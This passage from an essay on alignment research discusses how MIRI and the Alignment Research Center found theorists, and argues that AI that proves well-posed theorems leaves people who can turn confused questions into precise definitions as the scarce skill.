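Other organisations still want theorists. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (eregis, 2025) describes its reputation for unusually abstract work. Jacob Hilton, who attended two of MIRI's workshops as a mathematician, was working there in 2024. The centre can also draw on theoretical physics. Mike Winer, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, met eregis at a workshop on AI and physics in New York and arranged eregis's invitation to the centre. MIRI had found most of its early researchers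 in much the same way, by bringing people together and seeing who worked well on the problems.

The supply of mathematical ability has changed much more than the way theorists meet. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which its AI had found using an average of three hours of computing per problem. An alignment theorist with a precise question now has a good chance of getting an answer quickly. In July 2013 Will Sawin saved MIRI's researchers months by proving that an attractive idea about probability could not work. With systems like OpenAI's, a researcher could test many such ideas in a week without finding a mathematician like Sawin for each one.

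However, OpenAI's 90 problems already had exact statements, and MIRI's hardest problems did not. Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that nobody could yet do this for alignment. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't check in the same way whether a definition of "trust" or "optimization" captures what matters about a real system. Mowshowitz observes that AI is good at the kind of research taste that people can measure, but MIRI never found a way to measure the kind it wanted.

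If AI systems remain weaker at choosing definitions than at proving theorems, the people in short supply will be those Taylor described in 2016, who can take a confused question and state part of it mathematically. Contest results would then be an even worse guide to who should work on alignment than they were in 2012, because contests test skill at the part of the job that a machine can do.
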